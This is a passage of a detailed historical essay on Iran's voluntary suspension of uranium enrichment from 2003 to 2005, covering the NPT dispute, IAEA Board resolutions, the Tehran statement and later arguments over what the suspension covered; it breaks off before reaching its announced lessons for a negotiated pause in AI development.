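# Iran's voluntary suspension of uranium enrichment, 2003 to 2005, and its lessons for a negotiated pause in AI development

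## Uranium enrichment, the treaty right and the crisis of 2003

Iran suspended its uranium enrichment work, in stages and with interruptions, between late 2003 and early 2006. It did so under two agreements with Britain, France and Germany (the E3): a joint statement of 21 October 2003 in Tehran and the Paris Agreement of 15 November 2004. The parties called the suspension voluntary in both texts, and Iran did not give up the right to enrich that it claimed under international law. Iran resumed work in steps from August 2005. The episode is relevant to proposals for a negotiated pause in AI development because a government agreed to stop building something it wanted, believed it was entitled to, and could turn to civil or military use.

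### From ore to centrifuge

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons generally need more than 90 per cent, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2005), a collection of documents that the British government put before Parliament.

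Iran planned to do every step itself. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, describes the steps. Mills turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant at Isfahan turns the yellowcake into uranium tetrafluoride (UF4) and then into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when gently heated. Iran designed the plant to process 200 tonnes of uranium a year in this form.

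The gas goes to Natanz to be enriched in centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 concentrates towards the wall and the gas near the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, with each stage passing its richer gas to the next. Iran was building a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000, and declared that both would enrich to no more than 5 per cent uranium-235. The product would go back to Isfahan to be made into reactor fuel.

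The machines that enrich uranium to 5 per cent can also take it to 90 if operators feed the enriched gas through again or connect the cascades differently. By 5 per cent, most of the work is done. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 175. To get from there to 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, but on the unit engineers use to allow for that, making reactor-grade material still takes roughly three quarters of the work of making weapons-grade. A country with a working fuel plant and a stock of low-enriched uranium is therefore much of the way to bomb material, whatever its intentions.

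### What the treaty permits

The governing text is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which Iran ratified in 1970 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2021). Article II commits states without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them or seek help in making them. Article III requires these states to accept safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material to check that none goes into weapons.

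The dispute is over Article IV, under which nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "in conformity with Articles I and II". (Article I forbids the nuclear-armed members to pass weapons on.) The word "enrichment" does not appear in the treaty.

IDSA's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’* describes Iran's position as a claim that the right covers every step of making fuel, including enrichment. The lawyer Daniel Joyner defended a similar reading in a debate at the Carnegie Endowment (2011). He started from the Lotus principle, the rule that states may do whatever international law does not forbid, and concluded that only Articles I and II limit the right. His opponent, Christopher Ford, replied that by accepting the requirement to conform with those articles, states had waived any claim to the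 right while violating them. Ford also thought Article IV could plausibly be read as a right to the benefits of nuclear technology, but not to any particular technology that inspectors could not adequately safeguard.

The drafting history does not fully support either side. Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, reviews it in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. During the negotiations, several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to fuel technology, and the negotiators adopted none of them. But the United States told other governments, and its own Senate in 1968, that the treaty did not prohibit enrichment under safeguards. George Perkovich, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2006), also found that the treaty neither explicitly grants a right to the technology nor specifically bans it. The British Foreign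 Secretary, in a preface defending the demand that Iran stop, conceded that the activities were "not specifically prohibited" and were permitted if exclusively peaceful.

The harder question is what happens to the permission once a state has broken the rules. Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), a post on a specialist blog, identified this as one of two perennial disputes. The treaty's wording complicates the question because the conformity clause names Articles I and II but not Article III, which covers safeguards. The failures inspectors had documented in Iran by September 2003 were failures to report, which fall under Article III.

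Two arguments could close this gap. Goodman argues that safeguarded work is presumed peaceful and that a state forfeits this presumption by working in secret. Goldschmidt, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, and Perkovich argue instead, in *Correcting Iran's Nuclear Disinformation* (2007), that Iran had broken Article II itself. Their evidence includes a document in Iran's possession on casting uranium metal into hemispheres for weapon components. This charge is more serious, but it does little to justify asking Iran to stop in 2003, because Iran showed inspectors the document only about two years later. The case for a halt that year rested more on lost trust than on the wording of Article IV. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, later said a "probation period" was needed.

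Governments have still not settled whether the treaty includes a right to enrich uranium. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, the American delegate said there is no "inalienable right" to enrich, according to a commentary on Energy Central.

### What the IAEA Board can ask and what it can require

Iran's Safeguards Agreement, published by the IAEA as *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974), requires Iran to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declarations. This system is good at accounting for uranium a government has declared but much weaker at finding uranium it has hidden. To address this weakness, the IAEA offers a voluntary Additional Protocol, under which a state declares more of its activities and gives inspectors wider access. Iran did not sign one until 18 December 2003.

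Inspectors wanted to take swabs at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran that had made centrifuge parts. Iran at first refused, saying that only an Additional Protocol would oblige it to allow such visits and sampling. The IAEA accepted that Iran did not have to declare a parts workshop as a facility.

The inspectors answer to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can ask a country for almost anything, including a halt to enrichment, and the country can refuse. Article 18 of the Safeguards Agreement gives the Board a stronger power. If the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that no material has gone to weapons, it may call on Iran to take that action without delay, even while a dispute is in arbitration. But this power covers only verification. Turning off a declared centrifuge that inspectors are already watching does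 little to help them account for uranium, so it is hard to see how Article 18 could support an order to stop enriching.

The Board's main threat is referral, which means reporting a country to the UN Security Council. Under Article XII.C of the Statute of the IAEA, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then calls for a remedy and "shall report" the matter to the Council. Under Article 19 of the Safeguards Agreement, the Board may also report Iran if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, after giving Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. The Board's own penalties are slight and would have little effect on a government that is building its own plant with parts from a smuggling network. The Board can cut off IAEA assistance and ask for equipment back, and the agency can suspend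 a member's privileges.

The Security Council, by contrast, can impose sanctions and turn a request into an obligation. A joint statement to the Board by the UK, France, Germany and the United States (UK Government, 2025) described the Council's restored resolutions on Iran as "legally binding restrictions", including the suspension of all enrichment.

The Board's duty under "shall report" applies only after its members have formally found non-compliance, so in practice they have a good deal of choice, although VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, describes reporting as something the Board must do. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* separates the finding from the inspectors' report that comes before it, and notes that the Board can take the later steps together or one at a time. The gap between finding and referral can be long. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and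 referred the case to the UN Security Council only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

*Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006) is the UN record of the earlier referral. It consists of two short covering letters and some 200 pages of IAEA reports and resolutions going back to 2003. Iran spent most of the time between 2003 and February 2006 trying to prevent this referral.

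### Natanz and the undeclared uranium

In August 2002 the media reported claims by the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, that the government was building a large underground nuclear site at Natanz. The following month Reza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the IAEA's General Conference that his country planned 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power within two decades and was committed to complete transparency. ElBaradei asked him about Natanz at the same meeting, and they agreed on a visit in October. The visit did not take place until 21 and 22 February 2003, when Iran first declared the two enrichment plants at Natanz. More than 100 centrifuge casings were already standing in the pilot hall.

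Building Natanz in secret was not by itself clearly illegal. Under the rules Iran had accepted in the 1970s, it had to give the IAEA design information at least 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. An Iranian ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, later argued that Iran therefore had no duty to disclose the plant before ElBaradei's visit. Goldschmidt and Perkovich calculated that notice was due in December 2002, because Iran put uranium gas into the first Natanz centrifuge on 25 June 2003. Iran was about two months late, which alone would hardly have caused a crisis.

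In the IAEA's report of 6 June 2003, ElBaradei found that Iran had failed to declare its import of 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991, its processing of some of that uranium, and the places where the work went on. (The IAEA gives nearly all its reports and resolutions on Iran the same title, so this report cites them by date.) Iran said it had thought the quantity too small to report. The IAEA answered that the threshold Iran had in mind applied only to advance notice of imports. ElBaradei granted that the quantities were not large and that the material would need much more processing before it could be used in a weapon. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA not ready to take Iran to UN* noticed that ElBaradei had avoided the word "violation" and written that Iran had "failed to meet its obligations".

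Some of Iran's explanations then proved false. One of the 1991 gas cylinders was lighter than it should have been, and 1.9 kilograms of UF6 were missing. Iran blamed leaking valves and later added that the storage area got very hot in summer. In October 2003 it admitted that technicians had used the gas to test centrifuges at the Kalaye workshop in 1999 and 2002. Officials had earlier assured the IAEA that no centrifuge had run on nuclear material before Natanz.

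The IAEA reported on 26 August 2003 that swabs from Natanz had picked up particles of two types of high-enriched uranium, although Iran said it had never enriched anything. Iran said the particles must have come in on imported centrifuge parts. That was possible, but it was hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that Iranians had developed the centrifuges themselves, since 1997, from open literature and computer simulation. The agency's experts recognised an early European design and judged that nobody could have got so far without testing on real gas. In August, Iranian officials changed their account, saying that the programme had begun in 1985 and that a foreign intermediary had supplied the drawings around 1987. When inspectors finally took samples at Kalaye that month, they found that Iran had extensively refitted the premises since March. The IAEA later concluded that the purpose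 was concealment.

After the Board set its deadline, Iran acknowledged that it had made practically every compound needed for conversion in laboratory experiments between 1981 and 1993, and that it had run a separate programme to enrich uranium with lasers. The agency also established that Iran had received components for 500 centrifuges through a clandestine network in the mid-1990s.

The US State Department spokesman, quoted in Dawn's *UN inspectors arrive in Tehran*, said that Washington had known for some time that Iran had a weapons programme; Iran's foreign ministry denied any breach of the NPT. The Crisis Group's *Dealing With Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2003) judged Iran's conduct consistent with a purely peaceful programme and not necessarily in violation of its obligations, but still "cause for unease". That was too generous about the 1991 import, since the IAEA had already found that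 Iran had clearly failed to report it. On whether Iran had a weapons programme, though, it seems a fair reading of what anyone outside Iran could show in 2003, since inspectors had repeatedly caught Iran hiding things but had not found a bomb programme.

### The resolution of 12 September 2003

In June the Board had encouraged Iran not to put nuclear material into the centrifuges at Natanz. Six days after the chair summed up that discussion, Iran put nuclear material into them anyway, and by 19 August it was testing a cascade of ten machines.

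The United States wanted to go further than some other states at the September meeting, but it did not insist on a finding of non-compliance. Its ambassador, Kenneth Brill, told reporters that such a finding would have to go to the Security Council (Scoop, *IAEA Gives Iran One Last Chance to Disclose Nukes*, 2003). In his statement, he deferred to other members who wished to give Iran "a last chance to stop its evasions" (Scoop, *U.S. Urges IAEA resolution on Iran's nuke program*, 2003). The formal finding came two years later.

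The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 September 2003 (GOV/2003/69) contains two demands that later accounts often treat as one. In paragraph 3 the Board "calls on" Iran to suspend all further enrichment-related activities until the agency could give the assurances member states wanted. In paragraph 4 it "decides it is essential and urgent" that Iran remedy its failures and cooperate fully by the end of October. The actions listed there concern disclosure and access: a full declaration of imported centrifuge parts, unrestricted access for sampling, complete information on conversion experiments, and answers about how Iran had tested its centrifuges.

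The 31 October deadline therefore applied to giving a truthful account of Iran's nuclear programme, and the request to stop enriching had no deadline. The wording of paragraph 4, which set the deadline, also matches Article 18 of the Safeguards Agreement, the Board's strongest power short of referral, while paragraph 3, which asked for the suspension, has no such backing. The preamble even recorded the "inalienable right" of all member states to develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The Board also asked Iran to sign, ratify and implement the Additional Protocol, and to act in accordance with it in the meantime.

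In *Statement by Amb. Ali A. Salehi, Islamic Republic of Iran* (Salehi 2003), Iran's ambassador accused some governments of wanting an "express ticket to the Security Council". The Non-Aligned Movement (2003), a grouping mostly of developing countries, complained that the Board was asking Iran to go beyond both the NPT and the Additional Protocol. It also disliked the deadline because it might suggest that Iran need not cooperate after October. The request to suspend enrichment did go beyond both agreements, and the E3 would in effect concede this by accepting the word "voluntary".

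Iran could therefore have legally disclosed its nuclear activities and kept its centrifuges running, but doing so was politically risky. The Board had asked ElBaradei to report in November so that it could draw "definitive conclusions", and if it found non-compliance, it could refer the case to the UN Security Council. Iran's leaders had about seven weeks to argue over what to offer.

### Suspension and cessation

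The Board had asked Iran to suspend enrichment. A country that suspends enrichment keeps its centrifuges, its engineers and its legal claim, and can start again if the arrangement fails. Cessation would mean giving up enrichment for good and buying fuel from abroad. The E3 wanted cessation as the final outcome, but Iran would discuss only suspension, so suspension was the term both sides could accept.

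A temporary suspension of enrichment was easily confused with a lasting halt. In his preface of January 2005, the British Foreign Secretary wrote that Iran must "agree to suspend these activities" to build confidence, and then that Iran would have to obtain its nuclear fuel from abroad, like most countries with reactors. The second statement makes sense only if the halt was meant to last, because a halt of a year or two would not have changed where Iran's fuel came from. Iran's first power reactor, at Bushehr, was not yet running, and Iran was already negotiating with Russia for its fuel.

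## The Tehran statement of October 2003

### The argument in Tehran

The fullest Iranian account of those seven weeks is *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani, 2005), a speech to the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council, a state body for education and culture. Hassan Rouhani, who later became president, was secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top committee for foreign and security policy. Kane (2006), in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran*, dates the speech to October or November 2004 and reads it as a defence of the suspension. Rouhani therefore had reasons to make the decision look shrewd and unforced.

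Until mid-2003 Iran's atomic energy organisation ran both the technical and the political side of the nuclear case. When the secretariat of Iran's Supreme National Security Council took over the discussion that summer, Rouhani found that the organisation thought the case unimportant and expected to settle it at the next Board meeting, while the foreign ministry warned that the way ahead would be very difficult. Iranians were also arguing in public about whether accepting the Additional Protocol was a necessity or an act of treason.

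The September resolution proved the foreign ministry right. A committee of ministers studied it and concluded that Iran could cooperate fully and still be referred to the UN Security Council in November. The complete account of past activity that the Board had demanded would reveal enough undeclared work to justify referral, and an incomplete account would breach the resolution, which would also justify it.

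Some American officials saw it the same way. *With Deadline Looming, European Foreign Ministers Strike Deal to Restrict Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr, 2003) quotes a State Department official who expected a full declaration to contain "incriminating information". The official said the Board would then have a statutory obligation to find Iran in non-compliance and refer it, but that persuading the members would be an "uphill battle".

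Hiding its undeclared work was also becoming less practical for Iran. It learned that China and Russia had already told the IAEA about their dealings with Iran. The agency had a student's dissertation describing a secret test in Tehran, and a journal article by a scholar who had worked on another undeclared project. While Iran was preparing its declaration, an IAEA official advised the Iranians to be sure to include a test from 10 or 12 years earlier.

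Rouhani said Iran's leaders wanted to keep the case out of the Security Council for the time being, not to guarantee that it would never go there. The United States was "at the height of its pride" after taking Baghdad, he said, and Iran was not ready for the Council. Iran needed someone on the Board who would stand up to Washington. Some officials doubted that Europe was independent enough to do it. Others, including the foreign ministry, thought that three European foreign ministers would never travel to Tehran together. The leadership decided to invite them anyway and put Rouhani in charge of the whole case.

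### What the Europeans and the Americans wanted

The Europeans made the first approach in early August 2003, when the three foreign ministers sent Tehran a joint letter. They asked Iran to accept the Additional Protocol and halt enrichment, and offered the prospect of some cooperation on technology. According to Dawn, Washington lobbied hard to stop the letter because it feared a split between Europe and America. Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, answered European leaders on 18 August with a broad pledge never to divert the programme to military use. European diplomats were disappointed that he was not more specific.

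The invasion of Iraq that March had divided the three governments, with Britain taking part and France and Germany opposed, but Iran was an issue they could agree on. According to La Guardia (2003), in *How Straw defied the US hawks*, the ministers told the Iranians to deal with Europe or face the American army next door in Iraq, and implicitly told Washington not to try to drag their countries into another war. Britain had another reason to avoid a quarrel with Iran's Shia clerics, because a rising by Iraq's Shia majority would have made the occupation almost impossible to sustain.

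The French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, explained the visit in loftier terms in a *Le Figaro* article, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Agreed Statement at the End of a Visit* (2003). He wrote that letting Iran carry on would end in confrontation, and that the visit showed what Europeans could do when they assessed a threat and responded to it themselves. Trade also mattered. *Off the hook ...for now* (2003), a report on the deal in the business magazine MEED, noted that the crisis directly threatened a long-discussed trade agreement between Iran and the EU, and that Europe did not want to enforce sanctions that would damage its economic ties.

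The Iranians understood this. Jack Straw, then the British foreign secretary, told IranWire years later that his Iranian counterparts would have called the three Europeans their "human shield".

The American government wanted Iran to do what the Europeans were asking, but it did not want anyone to give Iran something in return. On the day of the visit, the State Department spokesman, Adam Ereli, said that Iran's obligations were not negotiable and that there had been no negotiation and no deal. When reporters pointed out that the ministers had openly offered easier access to technology, Ereli replied that it was premature to discuss later steps. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, called the statement welcome and said he would wait to see how Iran performed.

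### 21 October

Senior officials from the three foreign ministries went to Tehran first but failed to agree a text, so the main points were still open when the ministers arrived. Straw described the morning in *Iran’s new leader offers hope for the region*, an article on the Iranian news site YJC. The plan was to settle the statement early and see Khatami at 10.30. When that time passed without agreement, Rouhani proposed that they go to the president anyway. Straw said there was nothing to see him about, and his colleagues remarked that their planes were waiting at the airport. The talks adjourned, and Rouhani spent the break on the telephone to Khatami and the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, seeking more room to negotiate. The two sides reached agreement at about three in the afternoon.

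Rouhani later claimed that the bargaining had changed little, because Iran's leaders had already approved everything in the agreement and would have announced the same steps unilaterally if the talks had failed. Good evidence supports part of this claim. ElBaradei said on the day of the visit that Iran had promised him full disclosure the week before and had told him it was ready to conclude an Additional Protocol. Hossein Mousavian, one of the Iranian negotiators, made the same point about the Protocol in a newspaper interview carried by Shana (2003), an Iranian news agency.

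The claim is weaker for the suspension. Mousavian recalled that three days before the visit Khatami had said Iran might suspend enrichment "conditionally", which is hardly a decision to do it regardless. Rouhani said that Iran would have suspended "parts" of its fuel programme on its own, whereas the agreed text covers "all" enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium, the other bomb material, from used reactor fuel). And if Khamenei and Khatami had settled everything in advance, it is unclear why Rouhani had to phone them. He may have been bluffing, since Mousavian admitted that Iran had kept its decisions quiet to win concessions. Most likely, Iran would have disclosed and signed anyway, but the Europeans got a wider suspension than it would have offered alone.

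### The text, clause by clause

The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Tehran Declaration* (2003) gives the official wording. In paragraph 2 the Iranian authorities "informed the Ministers" of their government's decisions, and in paragraph 3 the ministers "informed the Iranian authorities" of their own views. Because the two sides formally made separate announcements, Rouhani could tell reporters that Iran had acted voluntarily, and Ereli could say that nobody had made a deal.

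Iran's first decision was to cooperate fully with the IAEA, resolve all outstanding questions "through full transparency", and correct "any possible failures and deficiencies", although the agency had already documented several failures in June. Two days later Iran's ambassador gave ElBaradei a large set of documents and, according to IAEA (2003), assured him that the declaration was comprehensive and accurate.

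Probably no one in Tehran could have known that. François Nicoullaud, then the French ambassador, heard from a high-ranking official that after the meeting Rouhani sent a circular ordering every civilian and military agency to report its past and current nuclear work. In *Rouhani and the Iranian Bomb*, Nicoullaud (2013) writes that the negotiators' main difficulty was finding out what was going on in their own system. Two days was not long to collect the answers. Iran also left out the designs it had bought for a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, which it certainly knew about. Rouhani said afterwards that Iran had meant to disclose them later.

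Iran's second decision was to sign the Additional Protocol, begin ratification, and behave in the meantime as though the Protocol applied. The clause set no date for completing ratification, which needed a vote in parliament, but it did bring inspectors in quickly. In late 2003 senior Iranian officials ordered a halt to a secret programme of weapons research, as American intelligence acknowledged in 2007 and the IAEA reported in 2011. Nicoullaud thinks the inspections played a large part in this halt, which no one could mention in the statement. He believes that Rouhani was the main actor, and that he acted partly because the wider inspections had made discovery too likely. His evidence for Rouhani's role is thin, since it consists of two conversations with officials who could not admit that the programme existed.

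The suspension came third in the statement. The sentence begins with Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy, followed by the concession that Iran has "decided voluntarily" to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, "as defined by the IAEA". On its face, the wording is also narrower than the Board's September request that Iran suspend "enrichment-related activities", a phrase that could include the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The ministers and Rouhani dropped "related" and left the agency to decide what counted as enrichment, a question that Iran and the Europeans disputed for much of the following year.

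The three European governments recognised Iran's right "to enjoy peaceful use of nuclear energy in accordance with the NPT". They did not mention enrichment, so the clause did not settle the old argument about Article IV. Mousavian nevertheless told his interviewer that the Europeans had for the first time recognised "all Iran's rights" under the treaty. The ministers also said that the Protocol was in no way intended to undermine a country's sovereignty, national dignity or national security. This was addressed to Iranians who suspected that hostile powers would use inspections for spying.

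According to Rouhani, the ministers' most important promise in the meeting was that if Iran presented a complete picture, they would resist American pressure and not allow the case to go to the Security Council. The written statement does not mention the Council. In place of the promise, it contains the ministers' view that if Iran carried out its decisions in full and ElBaradei confirmed it, this "should enable the immediate situation to be resolved by the IAEA Board".

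The promise of technology was vaguer still. Iran "could expect easier access to modern technology" and supplies in various fields, but only after international concerns, "including those of the three Governments", had been fully settled. The promise did not specify nuclear technology, and it let the Europeans judge whether they owed Iran anything. In Parliament, Straw (2003) stressed that Iran could expect this access "only once" those concerns were fully resolved. According to Mousavian, the Europeans had made a more specific offer in the talks, to supply fuel and help build a power plant if Iran gave up enrichment permanently. Iran refused, and the offer was left out of the text. The last clause promised cooperation on regional security, including a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

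### What the text left out

The statement does not list the activities that Iran would stop. Running centrifuges on uranium gas plainly counted as enrichment. But the statement did not include a definition that would settle whether assembling centrifuges, making their parts, or converting yellowcake into uranium gas at Isfahan also counted.

The statement also had no start date. Kerr reported that a week after the visit Iran had not stopped enrichment, and its foreign minister was saying that "technical" issues still had to be resolved. On 10 November, Iran told the IAEA that the suspension began that day. According to the agency's announcement, Iran would halt all activities at the Natanz site, produce no feed material for enrichment and import no enrichment-related items. Iran had written this list itself, though it was more precise than anything in the Tehran statement.

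The missing end date attracted more attention at the time. Hamid Reza Asefi, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said within days that the suspension was temporary and that Iran would resume enrichment whenever necessary. The Crisis Group called the suspension the most fragile part of the deal and warned that it could unravel the whole agreement unless the parties settled its length. The group wanted an indefinite halt or, failing that, a promise that Iran would resume enrichment only under permanent international monitoring, perhaps in plants it managed jointly with others.

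A suspension doesn't need an end date if it has a test for ending. The IAEA's governors had set one in September, which required assurances from ElBaradei and satisfactory application of the Additional Protocol. The test was vague, but it made the end of the halt depend on a finding by inspectors. The ministers and Rouhani left it out of their statement. They made access to technology conditional on resolving "international concerns" but set no condition for ending the suspension. If Iran claimed that it had shown enough good faith and the Europeans disagreed, they had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

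The statement also did not specify what would follow if either side broke its commitments. In practice, Europe could respond by no longer opposing Iran's referral to the UN Security Council, and Iran could respond by restarting its centrifuges. Either side could do this whenever it judged that the other had failed, and doing so would end the arrangement.

Some of this was probably haste, since the deadline was ten days away. But a fuller text would also have forced the two sides to address whether suspension would lead to cessation, a question they could not answer. The Europeans were betting that a series of tactical steps would become a strategic change, which one of Straw's aides told La Guardia can sometimes happen.

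The agreement's vagueness helped Rouhani win support for it in Tehran. Reformist and moderate conservative newspapers treated the visit as a diplomatic coup, but the far-right *Jumhuri-ye Islami* called the deal a "disgrace".

### The November Board

The Europeans had to act on their promise within a month. ElBaradei's report of 10 November listed Iran's admissions, which included enriching uranium and separating plutonium in undeclared facilities. The United States wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany drafted a resolution that did neither. On 18 November Powell (2003), in *Remarks by Secretary of State Colin L. Powell on Iran's Nuclear Program*, called an early version "deficient" because it had no "trigger mechanisms" in case of further trouble. He suggested that it might be better to have no resolution at all.

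By Friday 21 November the governors were deadlocked, and they adjourned for four days. *IAEA Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (Persbo, 2003) called the recess unprecedented. Rouhani said that Australia, South Korea and Japan backed the Americans and that the three Europeans stood firm. Russian diplomats told him that Britain opposing the United States was an interesting scene in political history.

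The Board adopted a compromise by consensus on 26 November. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran, Text and International Reaction, November 26* (2003) contains the full text. The governors "strongly" deplored Iran's "past failures and breaches of its obligation to comply" with its Safeguards Agreement, but did not use the term "non-compliance", the formal finding that would have triggered the duty to report. They also recorded ElBaradei's view that Iran had taken the "essential and urgent" actions they had demanded by the end of October, which settled the question of the deadline.

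Washington got its trigger in paragraph 8, which said the Board would meet immediately to consider all its options if "any further serious Iranian failures" came to light. This was weaker than it sounded, because it only sent Iran's case back to the Board, which already had it. The American ambassador, Kenneth Brill, said such failures would require an immediate report to the Security Council, while Rouhani said the paragraph had "no value". Rouhani's view was closer to the wording. Persbo also noted that nobody had settled who would decide whether a failure was serious. ElBaradei guessed that a small piece of equipment would probably not qualify and that a laboratory working on nuclear activities would.

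The Europeans' effect on the outcome is harder to judge. The United States was already isolated when it pushed for referral in September, before any deal, according to Arab News' *Iran in Breach of UN Nuclear Obligations*. It might therefore have lost in November anyway. But Iran's confession had since made the legal case for referral much stronger, and Britain, America's closest ally, was now arguing against it. Rouhani, who had little trust in Europe, said the three governments had kept their word.

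The resolution also put the suspension into a Board document for the second time, on softer terms. The governors welcomed Iran's decision "voluntarily to suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities", restoring the wider phrase, and asked Iran to keep to it "in a complete and verifiable manner". They approved ElBaradei's plan to verify the suspension but did not repeat September's test for when it could end. A British minister, Denis MacShane, told Parliament in December that the resolution incorporated everything promised in Tehran and that the IAEA was primarily responsible for ensuring compliance, according to Hansard (2003). It is not clear, though, that ending a voluntary suspension would have counted as a "failure" under paragraph 8. Rouhani had already concluded on 27 November that Iran could decide for itself if and when to start enriching again, since the agency had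 asked for no legal commitment.

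## The dispute over what Iran had suspended, November 2003 to September 2004

The Tehran statement left the IAEA to define enrichment. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's ambassador to the agency, recalls in *Did Hassan Rouhani Dupe Europe in 2003?* that the three European governments hoped for a definition broad enough to stop work at the Isfahan conversion plant, where Iran planned to start making UF6 during 2004. ElBaradei chose a narrow one because he judged it more accurate. His definition covered running, testing or installing centrifuges, putting material into any plant that could separate isotopes, and building, testing or operating such a plant.

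The definition did not cover making centrifuge parts, assembling centrifuges or producing the gas to feed them. Iran could therefore keep its promise to the Europeans and still accumulate much of what it would need to enrich uranium once the suspension ended. Over the next ten months, Iran and the IAEA Board issued a series of texts that differed on which activities the suspension covered.

| Text | Running and installing centrifuges | Making parts and assembling centrifuges | Producing UF6 |
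|---|---|---|---|
| ElBaradei's definition | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Iran's notice, 10 November 2003 | Covered | General wording; only Natanz and imports named | Covered |
| Iran's note, 29 December 2003 | Covered | No new contracts; existing ones continue | Described as not happening; no promise |
| Iran's note, 24 February 2004 | Covered | Covered "to the furthest extent possible" | Not mentioned |
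| Board resolution, 18 June 2004 | Board asks for a halt | Board asks for a halt | Board asks for a halt |
| Iran's letter, 23 June 2004 | Still suspended | Iran to resume on 29 June | Outside the suspension, in Iran's view |
| Board resolution, 18 September 2004 | Board asks for a halt | Board asks for a halt | Board asks for a halt, including tests |

### From the November notice to the December note

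In its notice of 10 November 2003, Iran went further than ElBaradei's definition by promising not to produce feed material for enrichment. Feed material means UF6, so Iran was offering the halt at Isfahan that the Europeans had not obtained under the definition. The IAEA announced these terms the same day in a press release, which the Acronym Institute reproduced in *Iran to sign Additional Protocol, IAEA Press Release and Statement, November 10* (2003).

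Two days later Iran shut down the centrifuges in the pilot hall at Natanz, and inspectors sealed the points where gas enters and leaves the cascade. On 5 December the agency sent Iran a plan for verifying the suspension and asked it to confirm that it would work on that basis. According to the IAEA's report of 1 June 2004, the plan assumed that Iran would make no feed material.

Iran promised less in its note of 29 December than in its November notice, though the note was longer. Its firm commitments closely followed ElBaradei's definition. Iran would not run or test centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant, put uranium into any centrifuge, or install machines in either hall. It would also remove nuclear material from enrichment plants "if and to the extent practicable". The rest of the note was worded more loosely. Iran did "not intend" to make new contracts for centrifuges and their parts,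 which left existing contracts in force. It invited the IAEA to supervise the storage of all machines "assembled during the suspension period", so it evidently meant to keep assembling them, and by mid-January it had assembled about 120 more.

In December, Iran wrote of UF6 that there "is no production of feed material" in the country. This was true, because the plant at Isfahan was not ready. But the sentence described only the present, although Iran's November undertaking had been about the future. It is not clear whether anyone in Vienna noticed the change at the time. The IAEA's report of 24 February 2004 listed the sentence among Iran's other statements without comment.

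### The Brussels understanding

Jenkins writes that the Europeans started trying to close the gaps as soon as they could. They partly succeeded in February 2004, when they reached an agreement with Rouhani in Brussels. On 24 February Iran told the IAEA that it would stop assembling and testing centrifuges and would suspend the domestic manufacture of parts, including work under existing contracts, "to the furthest extent possible". If a contractor could not stop, Iran would store the parts and let the agency seal them. Iran also confirmed that the suspension applied to every facility in the country, but the suspension still did not cover UF6.

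The Europeans' offer in return is known mainly from Iran's account. The IAEA's *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005) contains a note in which Iran quotes the three governments' commitment to "work actively to gain recognition at the June 2004 Board" of Iran's efforts. After that, the Board would return to its normal practice and consider Iran only when ElBaradei thought a report was necessary. The offer was valuable to Iran because the Board had been discussing its case at almost every meeting for a year.

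The understanding ran into trouble the same day, 24 February, when the IAEA reported that Iran had left its designs for the advanced P-2 centrifuge out of its October 2003 declaration, which was supposed to be complete. In November the Board had promised to meet at once if it learned of a serious failure, and the omission looked like one. But on 13 March the governors only "deplored" it and put off until June any decision on how to respond. They called Iran's decisions of December and February "useful steps" and asked Iran to extend the suspension to all enrichment-related activities throughout the country.

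In the IAEA's *Excerpt from the Record of the 1094th Meeting* (2004), Iran's delegate, Amir Zamaninia, still complained that a single country and a few associates had imposed the resolution on the Board. He predicted that Iran would have met all its obligations by the next session, in June. The Non-Aligned Movement also hoped the matter would be settled then, and said it expected the Board to reach "appropriate conclusions". The European Union welcomed the February decision but said it wanted parts production to stop even where contracts already existed.

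### Three contractors who kept working

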